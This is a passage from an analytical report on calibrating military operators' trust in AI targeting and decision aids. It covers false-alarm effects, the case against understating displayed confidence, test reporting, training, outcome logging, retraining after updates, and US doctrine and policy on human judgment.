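Nobody can measure $p$ properly for proposed plans. Pfaff notes that methods such as validation and calibration help least when software generates plans, predictions or assessments of enemy intent. A rough guess may still be enough if the staff has time. Suppose the staff believes only that 10% to 30% of the software's plans are seriously flawed. With the other values from the first row, questioning is worthwhile throughout that range if it catches at least 15% of the flawed plans. That is a low threshold, but it is uncertain whether questioning would meet it.

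### What false alarms do to attention

A prompt to question correct advice is a kind of false alarm, and a low threshold produces many of them. Of the recommendations just above the 2.5% threshold, 39 in 40 are right. An analyst who examines them carefully will almost always find nothing wrong, and may reasonably stop doing so.

The experiment *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) found that people made poor use of a warning system's information whether or not it was valid. In the later paper *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer calls acting on an alarm "compliance" and carrying on as normal when there is no alarm "reliance", a narrower meaning than the usual one. Ideally, compliance would depend on how often alarms are right, and reliance on how often silence is right. False alarms would then lower only compliance, and missed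 problems would lower only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this for the US Army with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge for failures, which occurred in half of the 80 trials. Some students had no alarm to help them, some had a perfect one, and others had one that was right in only 60% of trials. One group's imperfect alarm sounded at every failure but also in 32 of the 40 trials without one, while another's never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told students which kind of mistake to expect.

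Students whose alarm never missed a failure but gave false alarms took 1.9 seconds on average to report a failure, compared with 0.9 seconds for those whose alarm missed failures and 0.8 seconds for those with no alarm. They were also worse than students with no alarm at telling failures from normal readings.

The false alarms also lowered reliance. When this alarm was silent, the gauge was always safe, so students could have given the joystick their full attention. But they followed the target worse than students with the perfect alarm, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. Missed failures lowered reliance but did not slow responses to the alarms that did sound. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, and may lower people's trust in the aid as a whole. Each group had only about eight students, but the pattern resembles earlier results from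 simulated drone flights. One of those studies, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, tracked where people looked. Frequent false alarms drew their eyes to the instruments behind the alarm and away from their other tasks.

Records from air traffic control are more reassuring, as controllers there may cope quite well with frequent nuisance alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of en-route collision alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar data around 497 collision alerts, of which 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not respond more slowly to true alerts or leave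 more of them unanswered.

Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, which probably explains much of the difference. They were already watching the aircraft, so they did not depend on the alert and could quickly dismiss a false one. An analyst seeing an image for the first time does not have that advantage. The comparison of facilities was also observational, so those with many false alerts may have differed in other ways.

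False alarms may cause other problems even for people who keep responding to them. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) examines a system in which almost every collision alert was false. Of the 26 controllers surveyed, 19 reported a higher workload and 10 said they were less aware of the situation.

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly military analysts tire of prompts to question recommendations, but the rule lets us calculate how much tiring would matter. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, with a 3% chance of error on each of 900 and a 30% chance on each of the other 100. Both error rates are above the 2.5% threshold. The table shows the total net benefit of prompting.

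| Which recommendations trigger a prompt | $d$ | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 doubtful ones | 60% | 1,665 |
| All 1,000, and users stay attentive | 60% | 1,949 |
| All 1,000, and users tire | 10% | −902 |

The 900 extra prompts add little even if users stay attentive, and they badly weaken the policy if users tire. Long before $d$ falls to 10%, they become counterproductive. If they lower it from 60% to anything below 55%, the unit would do better to prompt only about the doubtful recommendations. The rule's threshold is therefore too low for a system that prompts often, because it doesn't account for the effect of each prompt on the next.

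If a system prompts selectively, analysts may take the absence of a prompt as a sign that a recommendation is safe. At a 3% error rate, about 27 of the 900 recommendations without a prompt would be wrong. Analysts need to know that figure, or their trust in the unprompted recommendations will gradually increase.

### Understating the system's confidence

A designer who wants more questioning can lower the threshold for prompts and still display the system's measured chance of being right. Alternatively, if users tend to trust the system too much, the designer could have it display 80% when that measured chance is 90%, in the hope that the understatement offsets their excess trust.

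*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* gives some support for biasing a system toward questioning. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) modelled how people respond to advice and used the model to adjust the confidence that participants saw. Their mathematics implies that a display should understate confidence for people who give advice too much weight and overstate it for people who give it too little. Their participants gave advice too little weight, and in a follow-up test with 100 people in the UK, those who saw overstated confidence finished 5.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the original figures.

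Overstating confidence therefore worked best in that experiment, whereas a cautious military designer would choose to understate it. An army would need good evidence that its own users trust the system too much before doing so. Vodrahalli and colleagues also say that their methods are not currently suitable for practical use. They acknowledge that an adjusted confidence figure can mislead the user, and that they did not study how people adapt to it over time.

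Understated confidence produced poor results in a direct test. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 252 people to identify American cities from photographs. Participants answered alone, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. In one experiment, participants weren't told whether the stated confidence was accurate. In another, they learned at the start whether it was too low, accurate or too high, and had ten practice tasks with feedback.

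| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted, not told | Accuracy gained, not told | Advice adopted, told | Accuracy gained, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (understated) | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overstated) | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

Understating the system's confidence by ten points nearly halved the benefit of its advice. By the researchers' measures, it made people reject more correct advice without reducing their reliance on wrong advice. Only 29% of those who weren't told about the understatement noticed that the stated confidence was too low.

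Participants who were told that the AI's stated confidence was too low should have trusted it more than the number suggested, but they hardly did. They also came to trust the AI's answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before. Li and colleagues found a similar loss of trust when the stated confidence was too high. A user who discovers that a military display understates its confidence might react in the same way and discount the advice twice, first because of the low number and again out of suspicion.

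Suppose three operators are each right 80% of the time without help, and a display subtracts ten points from the aid's true accuracy.

| How the operator reads the display | True accuracy | Displayed | Believed | Effect compared with an honest display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trusts it, and adds ten points | 75% | 65% | 75% | Correctly ignores the aid, gaining 5 points |
| Takes it literally | 85% | 75% | 75% | Wrongly ignores the aid, losing 5 points |
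| Has found out, and subtracts ten points in suspicion | 95% | 85% | 75% | Wrongly ignores the aid, losing 15 points |

The adjustment helps only operators who have the bias it was designed to cancel. An operator who learned of the adjustment and added the ten points back would make the same decisions as with an unadjusted display.

People can learn to make that correction if they get enough feedback. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people judged whether an AI was right from its stated confidence, with immediate feedback after each judgment. Among those who saw understated confidence, accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten trials to 88% in the last ten of 50. The task was unusually easy to learn, because confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Still, the result suggests that understatement loses its effect where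 feedback is good. The effect would last longest in units that rarely learn whether a recommendation was right, but those units would also struggle to discover that it was doing harm.

Understated confidence figures can also have side effects. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their own judgement can move towards the AI's displayed confidence. If a low figure makes analysts less confident in both the software and themselves, it may not change which of the two they follow. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, low displayed confidence reduced trust in the AI and agreement with it, and made diagnosis take longer. An understated figure therefore causes delay too, even on recommendations that don't need a second look.

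The displayed number is also false, which affects more than the analyst's work. A targeting officer may use it to compare two reports, and other software may combine it with other estimates. Neither can do this correctly without accounting for how much the designer subtracted. Li and colleagues ask whether developers should be allowed to adjust confidence even with good intentions, and call for a common standard.

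An enemy might also want to lower users' trust in a system below what it deserves. In the thesis *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics*, US Marine Corps officer Thompson (2021) examines how to weaken an opponent's human-AI teams by undermining their trust. Users who lose trust will probably either monitor the software so closely that they lose the benefit of its speed, or stop using it. An army risks the same outcomes if it understates its own system's confidence.

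On this evidence, reporting confidence honestly and using selective prompts is much better than understating confidence. Analysts can see the prompts, commanders can change the threshold for them when there is less time, and nobody has to believe a false number. Understatement might still be defensible as a temporary fix for a well-measured bias. But if the system is overconfident, lowering its stated confidence to match test results is ordinary calibration and makes the display more accurate.

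### People who already doubt the system

A bias toward questioning could lead personnel who already under-use good advice to use it even less. None of the four experiments on military personnel found heavy deference to an algorithm, and the Israeli participants preferred human analysts. If most users are already sceptical, designing against over-trust addresses the wrong problem.

Scepticism can raise the threshold for prompting in two ways. A prompt may more easily lead sceptical users to reject correct advice, which raises $f$. They may also catch most errors without a prompt, which lowers $d$, since $d$ counts only the extra errors that the prompt helps them catch. If $f$ is 30% instead of 5%, the threshold in the first row of the original table rises from 2.5% to 6.3%. If $d$ also falls from 60% to 10%, the threshold rises to 31%. The hypothetical aid is wrong 30% of the time in clutter,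 so prompting these users would do slightly more harm than good even there.

It is uncertain how closely real personnel resemble these sceptics, because those experiments did not show how often people rejected advice that would have helped them. The same unit may contain people who trust the software too much. The objection is therefore a good reason to measure $d$ and $f$ for the people who will use the system and to avoid one fixed level of prompting for everyone, but a weaker reason to abandon prompts altogether.

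Designers could also prompt people who are about to reject a recommendation. The costs then change places. The prompt helps if the advice is right and the user reconsiders, and it does harm if it persuades them to accept wrong advice. It is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,d\,M > c + p\,f\,L$$

Here $d$ is the chance that the prompt leads the user to accept correct advice they would otherwise have rejected, and $f$ is the chance that it leads them to accept wrong advice. With the values from the first row, this kind of prompt is worthwhile whenever the advice is less than 45% likely to be wrong. The hypothetical aid's error rate would be below that threshold in both clear conditions and clutter.

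That result depends heavily on $f$, because the loss from accepting wrong advice is large. If the prompt leads people to accept wrong advice 20% of the time instead of 5%, it is worthwhile only when the chance of error is below 19%, so it is not worthwhile in clutter. A message that presses an officer to reconsider a refusal to strike could easily have that effect. It would be safer to ask the officer what further evidence would settle the question, and to offer another drone pass before either answer becomes final.

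## How can testing, training and feedback correct what operators believe?

Until someone measures how often the system is wrong, designers can't set a sensible threshold for prompts, and operators can't decide when to override a recommendation. Testers measure the system alone and then with its users, and report the results for each condition. Trainers teach those results, and units correct them as they learn what their targets really were. If any of these steps fails, operators may keep believing something false, even if the original test was excellent.

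### What a useful test reports

For each condition that operators will meet, a test report should give:

- how many launchers the system missed, and how many harmless vehicles it flagged
- how many images of each kind the testers used
- how often operators were right alone, how often the system was right alone, and how often they were right together.

A unit needs separate figures for false alarms and misses so that it can combine them with its own base rate and work out what share of its alerts will be right.

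Sample sizes matter most in the rarer conditions. Suppose a test uses 1,000 images, only 20 of them cluttered, and the system is right on 14 of those 20. Its true accuracy in clutter could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. An operator who is right 80% of the time when working alone can't tell from this whether to follow the system. If it were right on 140 of 200 cluttered images, the range would narrow to about 63% to 76%, so the operator should ignore the system in clutter.

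Testers can't cover every condition this thoroughly. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output. It adds that frequent changes to the systems make it harder to generalise from any one test. It therefore seems sensible to use most test images for conditions where the system and the operator are about equally good, since a more precise figure there could change what the operator should do.

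The report also has to describe conditions in terms operators can recognise. An analyst can see when "trees cover more than half the vehicle", but can't recognise "low similarity to the training data" unless the display shows it.

### When the team does worse than its better member

Tests of the system alone don't show what happens when people use it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) notes that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations. Suppose an aid is right on 90 of 100 images and an operator is right on 80, with independent mistakes. If the operator follows the aid at random in half of their disagreements, the operator's final answers will be right on about 85 images, fewer than the aid alone.

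| Who is right at first | Images | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 72 | 72 |
| Only the aid | 18 | 9 |
| Only the operator | 8 | 4 |
| Neither | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 85 |

The team beats the operator but does worse than the aid. When there are only two possible answers, and people change their minds only when the aid disagrees with them, the team's accuracy is

$$T = A + r - w$$

where $A$ is the aid's accuracy, $r$ is the share of all cases in which the operator rightly overrides it, and $w$ is the share in which they wrongly do. Here that gives 90% + 4% − 9% = 85%. Operators therefore make the team more accurate than the aid only if more than half of their overrides are right. An army that counts a wrongful strike as much worse than a missed launcher might accept a lower share for decisions not to strike.

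Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, found a small shortfall of this kind. Online participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. They were right 78.5% of the time alone, the AI was right 79.0%, and together they were right 77.2%. The drop could be due to chance, but combining people with an AI of similar accuracy clearly didn't produce the gain one might hope for.

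The best-known recent military results don't measure how well people and software perform together. In the US Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, software proposed courses of action for a complex battle. According to the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people produced, and the tools were up to 90% faster. These figures don't show the quality of the plans officers chose with the software's help, or how often an officer would have caught one of the 3% that were bad.

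Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds that Air Force training doesn't typically cover such a scenario, so the planners might do much better on familiar missions. The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools. If five tools were all really 90% accurate and each produced 30 plans, the best would score about 96% on average by luck alone. The Air Force may have used many more plans, but operators should see the results for the tool they will use, preferably from a fresh test.

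Operators also need a plainer account of test results than publicity gives them. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts an enthusiastic press release about the previous experiment, DASH 2, with a more measured analysis given at a conference days later.

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) tells operational testers to evaluate the human-machine team as well as the model. They should assess how well users can predict the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions in which it is expected to perform, and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The manual also requires an independent set of test data that developers never see, with some examples unlike the training data.

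Practice seems to lag behind the policy. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) say that testing has focused on the technology's performance and reliability rather than how it works with its operators. The policy also has a large gap. The manual does not apply to generative AI, and the guidebook leaves emerging generative AI issues to later editions, so testers have much less guidance on chatbots like the one behind the report on the Chinese ship.

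### Briefings

The simplest way to pass on test results is to tell people. Giving an overall reliability figure improved reliance in the Canadian rifle-aid experiment, but such a figure doesn't show which conditions are good or bad for the aid. In Mozannar and colleagues' study, every participant saw a card describing how well people and the AI performed, yet people and the AI together still scored only 77.2%.

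Ventura and colleagues showed participants specific weaknesses of their skin-cancer system, but this had only a modest effect on calibration. Inattention probably does not explain the result, because a check of whether participants had taken in the demonstration found a clear difference between them and the other groups. People may understand that a system is fragile but not know how to act on that in the next case, particularly if it does not resemble the example they were shown.

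### Letting people experience failures

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, report the most relevant recent experiment with military personnel. In an F-16 simulator, 28 people, half of them pilots with military backgrounds, flew missions alongside four autonomous drones against enemy air defences. The drones' sensors gave a confidence score for each of five possible targets per mission, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. After attacking a target or dismissing it as a decoy, participants learned whether they had been right. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout.

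Each person flew four missions. According to the paper's text, the recommendations were good throughout one mission, bad throughout another, good then bad in a third, and bad then good in the fourth. Trust averaged 3.82 in the two missions that began well and 2.37 in the two that began badly. People reacted to failures when they received prompt feedback, which Ventura and colleagues' participants never got.

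Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchored trust, and that a change in accuracy during a mission did not significantly shift it. If so, a detector that does well in its first week could keep a good reputation long after the enemy learns to fool it. But the evidence for anchoring is weak. The researchers compared average trust over whole missions, and three of the five recommendations in each mixed mission came before the change, so the averages could have stayed close even if trust moved substantially afterwards. The paper's text and table also give different sequences of good and bad recommendations for two of the missions. CAE USA, a simulation and training company, employs the researchers and funded the study.

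Trainees can learn the wrong error rate from simulated failures. If half of the cases in an exercise are failures, they may leave believing the system is wrong half the time. Trainers could include many failures so that people learn to recognise them, but they should then tell trainees the system's real error rate under each condition. Drills that contain only successes, or only real missiles as in the old Patriot training, can lead trainees to underestimate how often the system is wrong.

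### Having people predict the failures

A more demanding exercise makes trainees say in advance whether the system will be right. It can work like this:

1. The trainee sees an image without the system's answer and estimates the chance that the system will be right.
2. The trainee sees the system's answer and the truth.
3. The software scores the estimate and, after a few dozen images, shows the trainee's average estimate for each condition beside the system's real accuracy.

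The Brier score, a common way to score estimates, gives a penalty of $(q-o)^2$, where $q$ is the trainee's estimate of the probability that the system is right, and $o$ is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The table shows the average penalty for three trainees using the hypothetical aid described earlier, which is right 95% of the time in clear conditions and 70% of the time in clutter. The two conditions are equally common.

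| Estimate that the aid is right | Clear | Clutter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for every image | 0.048 | 0.273 | 0.160 |
| 82.5% for every image | 0.063 | 0.226 | 0.144 |
| 95% in clear conditions, 70% in clutter | 0.048 | 0.210 | 0.129 |

The trainee who says 82.5% every time is right about the average but scores worse than the one who knows both figures. The score therefore rewards resolution, but it would take about 130 images for the expected difference between the two trainees' scores to reach twice its standard error.

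Research on trust rarely uses such methods. Fike and colleagues found that none of the six studies they reviewed compared people's beliefs with outcomes in a formal calibration analysis. *Learning to Trust* comes closest to testing this kind of training. In that experiment, people who received immediate feedback learned to correct for an AI's understated confidence, though the task was unusually easy.

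When the signs of failure are less obvious, some people never find them. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) describes training in which people worked through chosen examples and saw after each one how they and the AI had done. About half worked out where the AI went wrong, and their performance improved. The other half presumably needed someone to tell them the pattern.

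Mozannar and colleagues used software to compare earlier participants' results with the AI's, find groups of images where people relied on the AI too much or too little, and describe each group in words. New participants learned these descriptions, along with advice on whether to use or ignore the AI for each group. They scored 82.6% on the traffic-light task, compared with 77.2% for people without this training. They also used the AI's answer more often (25.5% of the time, up from 16.5%) and took about two seconds less per image.

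This is the best evidence that teaching people where an AI fails can improve their decisions, but the study had only 50 online participants per condition, who judged 20 images each. Participants whose training used groups found by another method scored 80.4%, and the difference of 2.2 points between the two versions is little more than one standard error. Practice with the task may therefore explain part of the gain. The training had no effect on a second task, in which people answered multiple-choice questions with help from the now outdated GPT-3.5. People scored 52.8% alone on that task and the AI scored 72.9%, so users had less to gain from learning when to overrule it.

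It seems best to tell operators the conditions in which the algorithm performs poorly, then have them make scored predictions on realistic images. No experiment has compared this combination with a briefing alone among military personnel. The West Point study compared cadets with civilians and did not train anybody, so its results are not evidence for training, although Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* presents them that way.

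Even less is known about how long any benefit lasts. Mozannar and colleagues tested people straight after training, Ventura and colleagues' sessions took about 34 minutes, and the F-16 sessions took two hours. Scielzo and Lin report that trust from one mission had no meaningful effect on the next. That was reasonable in an experiment where accuracy kept changing, but it doesn't suggest that lessons last. An army could find out cheaply by testing the same operators on new images after a week, a month and three months. It could then schedule refresher training for when their scores start to fall.

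### Turning logs into feedback

Training images eventually stop resembling what a unit sees, so operators also need feedback from real cases. A log of these cases must record both whether the operator accepted or overrode the advice and what the object turned out to be.

1. The software records the image, the conditions, the model version, the recommendation and its stated confidence, along with the operator's decision and any first answer.
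2. Staff later add what they have learned about the object from drone flights, ground reports or assessments of strike damage. A later report may give a place and time but no recommendation number, so somebody has to match them.
3. The software counts right and wrong approvals, and right and wrong rejections, for each condition and model version.
4. Operators see the counts beside their own estimates, and go through some of the images.

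Suppose an analyst overrode the system on 30 cluttered images last month and was right on 21. That analyst improved on the system's advice in clutter and should keep questioning it there. If the analyst was right on only 2 of 12 overrides in clear conditions, the analyst has good reason to defer to the system more when the view is clear. These numbers are small, so feedback based on several months of data or on results from several analysts would be more reliable.

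Some findings will stay uncertain, and staff should record them that way instead of counting them as successes.

GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, recommended in a report that military test policies require iterative testing and continuing input from end users. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

### When a unit learns only about the targets it struck

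A unit usually investigates the targets it hit, but may never find out about those it rejected. Suppose a system identifies 100 vehicles in clutter as launchers, and analysts approve strikes on 60 of them.

| Recommendations | Launchers | Other vehicles | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and struck | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Rejected | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| All | 70 | 30 | 70% |

If the unit learns only the results of the strikes, it will conclude that the system is right 83% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. The strikes were more accurate than the system because the analysts had already rejected two-thirds of its wrong recommendations. If a commander then reduced review because the system seemed so accurate, fewer of its errors would be caught. The analysts would also never learn that they had dismissed 20 real launchers.

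The bias can be worse if some outcomes are easier to confirm than others. A launcher that explodes leaves clear evidence, whereas a burnt-out lorry may leave investigators unsure. If they confirm 45 of the 50 launchers but only 5 of the 10 mistakes, the system will appear right 90% of the time.

A unit can correct much of this by following up a random sample of rejected recommendations with a drone, without striking anything. It then gives each result more weight the less likely the unit was to check it:

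$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{checked}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of recommendations, $y_i$ is 1 if recommendation $i$ was right and 0 if it was wrong, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the unit would check it. Suppose the unit learns the truth about all 60 strikes, checks a random 10 of the 40 rejected vehicles, and finds that 5 of those 10 were launchers. Each of those 5 counts as 4, so the estimate is (50 + 20)/100, or 70%.

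With a sample of only 10, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 82%. Pooling results from several units would narrow that range. The rejections to check also have to be chosen at random, because analysts who send drones only to the ones they feel unsure about will find launchers at a higher rate than they would among the rest.

None of this finds the launchers that the system never flagged. To estimate those omission errors, the unit would have to search a random sample of the areas where the system drew no boxes, ideally with people who haven't seen its output.

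### Retraining after an update

Operators who have learned exactly when to trust a system can be worse off when it improves. Suppose an update makes the hypothetical aid slightly less accurate in clear conditions but much more accurate in clutter. Working alone, the operator is still right 80% of the time in both.

| | Aid, clear | Aid, clutter | Operator trained on the old version | Operator trained on the new version |
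|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 95% | 70% | 87.5% | – |
| After the update | 90% | 88% | 85% | 89% |

The aid's average accuracy rises from 82.5% to 89%, but the trained operator's accuracy falls from 87.5% to 85%. The operator still ignores the aid in clutter, where the aid is now more accurate than the operator. Teaching the operator this in one short lesson would raise their accuracy to 89%.

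Changes this large are plausible. The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, says that a single adjustment to one algorithm in DASH 2 would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Updates may also come faster. Defense Mirror's *U.S. War Department Launches Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy* describes a plan to shorten development times and remove internal approval barriers, which could leave trainers less time between versions.

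Fully retraining everyone after every update would be impractical and often unnecessary. Testers could run the old and new versions on the same withheld images and compare the results in each condition. If operators would still do better to follow the aid in the same conditions as before, and to rely on their own judgement in the rest, a short notice is probably enough. If the better choice changes in any condition, operators should practise on images from that condition and make scored predictions before they use the new version for real decisions. They should also see examples that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, since they will have learned from experience not to check those.

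Staff should keep separate results for each version of the algorithm, because a year of data about the old version could outweigh the first month of data about the new one. Until enough field results arrive, operators will have to rely mainly on the new test.

Reverting to an earlier version of an aid also changes what operators need to know. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers should support ways of reverting to a prior version if a fielded system performs badly. Operators who had learned to follow the updated aid everywhere would then score only 82.5% with the old one, unless someone told them to stop following it in clutter.

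## What should doctrine require of commanders and their staffs?

An operator who knows where a decision aid fails still needs permission to overrule it, time to check it and another way to do the job. Doctrine and orders determine whether the operator has these. Existing laws and policies mostly call for human judgment in general terms and leave armies to work out what a staff must do before it approves a recommendation.

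### What the existing texts require

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the department last revised in January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to a comparison of allied policies on The Cove, an Australian Army website. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

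People disagree about whether the directive covers software that only gives advice. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, from an American think tank, argues that it doesn't, and that such software has escaped scrutiny because policymakers wrongly assume that it preserves human judgment. But in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official cited the directive when defending the military's use of AI, and said that it keeps a human operator in the loop. Maven is hard to classify. Once a human approves, it sends the fire order to an artillery unit, so a lawyer could treat the software and the gun together as a semi-autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to settle the question by counting the whole software "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

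On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an update to the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the department met it.

Congress may extend the rules to decision-support systems. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment. The House committee's version would have the Pentagon update the directive. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, says the proposal would require some governance of the decision-support systems used to plan strikes in Iran. The Senate draft is more detailed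 about machines than about people. According to Liang, it requires systems to allow supervision and intervention and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. NOTUS observes that the bill doesn't describe what the human judgment would look like. As of mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

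Two other texts apply more plainly to advice. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. States that endorse it agree to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not legally binding, and it does not mention the opposite error of rejecting good advice. Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024, covers AI across defence. It builds on five ethical principles, one of which requires relevant individuals to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. This comes close to requiring calibrated trust, but it sets no test of whether someone understands enough.

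The UN talks are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Working drafts from 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, and any of the 128 parties can block a decision (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The talks also concern weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human intervention, so an instrument would probably not cover a system that leaves every approval to a person.

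### What the Pentagon's strategy asks for

Policy on adoption is much more definite. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth released an "AI Acceleration Strategy" that aims to make the American military an "'AI-first' warfighting force", as Lawfare reports. One of its seven leading projects develops AI agents for battle management and decision support. Hegseth also ordered that companies accept "any lawful use" of their models, which Liang reads as a sign that the department would reassess earlier restraints. In March his deputy, Steve Feinberg, issued a memorandum that makes AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone" of the plan to connect the military's sensors and forces in one network, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

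NSPM-11 adds that the most advanced models should reach national security staff "without delay". It also orders a training curriculum on what AI can and can't do, and standard methods for testing it. Speed and calibration are therefore both official aims. Speed is likely to get more attention, because a headquarters can easily count how many people use Maven, but hardly any could say how well those people's trust matches its accuracy.

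None of these texts covers what a targeting cell should do at two in the morning with forty recommendations in the queue. The article on The Cove offers five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine does not yet provide them. Six kinds of rule seem worth comparing.

### Authorising named tasks and conditions

A commander could authorise software only for conditions in which testers have measured its performance. For the hypothetical aid, the order might allow version 6 to nominate vehicles in open country and require analysts to work without it in clutter. The order would then distinguish where the aid is reliable from where it is not, which individual operators may be unable to do. In the earlier example, knowing this distinction raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.5%.

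The evidence for this rule is indirect, and some of it points to a risk. West Point cadets relied more on an adviser described as extensively tested, although it was no better than the other adviser. An authorisation will probably raise trust in the same way, even if the tests behind it were poor. The authorisation should therefore state the test results and the software version, and it should expire.

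Most of the burden comes before the fighting, when testers have to cover each condition, and again after each release. A unit also loses the aid's help in every untested condition, including some where the aid would have done better than the analysts. Commanders will want exceptions. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a recent memorandum on counter-drone equipment that allows interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. Decision-support software could have the same arrangement.

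The rule becomes a formality if the order covers "all operations in theatre" or if exceptions become routine. Legislative text collected by ETO AGORA would require the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver of Directive 3000.09, and to give the reason and expected duration. As a similar safeguard, a brigade could report its own exceptions to the division.

### Suspending use when performance drops

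Authorisation to use the software is based on a test, but the enemy may find a decoy that fools the software a week later. A unit could therefore check a random sample of recommendations each week and, once the errors reach a set number, suspend the software, at least in the conditions where the errors occur.

Suppose the aid is normally wrong 5% of the time. The table shows how often two versions of the rule would suspend it in a given week.

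| Recommendations checked | Suspend at | Error rate still 5% | Error rate now 10% | Error rate now 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 errors | 9% | 26% | 62% |
| 50 | 6 errors | 4% | 38% | 95% |

With 50 checks, the unit would suspend a healthy system about twice a year and would nearly always notice a collapse within a week. It would usually miss a doubling of the error rate, at least at first. With ten checks, the rule is worse in every column.

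If each check takes half an hour, 50 of them take 25 hours a week. The larger burden is keeping enough people who can do the work by hand, since a headquarters that has cut its analysts can't really suspend any system. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects essential skills, and would set up a repository of failures and near misses, which could warn other units running the same version. It would also assign the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work against adaptive adversaries. Liang notes that the department's budget request cuts that office's funding by two-thirds.

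Suspending the software is most disruptive when it is used most, so a commander will be tempted to waive a suspension during an offensive. It would help to give the decision to someone whose success doesn't depend on the number of strikes, and let the commander overrule that person in writing. American policy at least leaves the decision to the military. Under NSPM-11, no company may have the ability to disable an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

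### A second source before a strike

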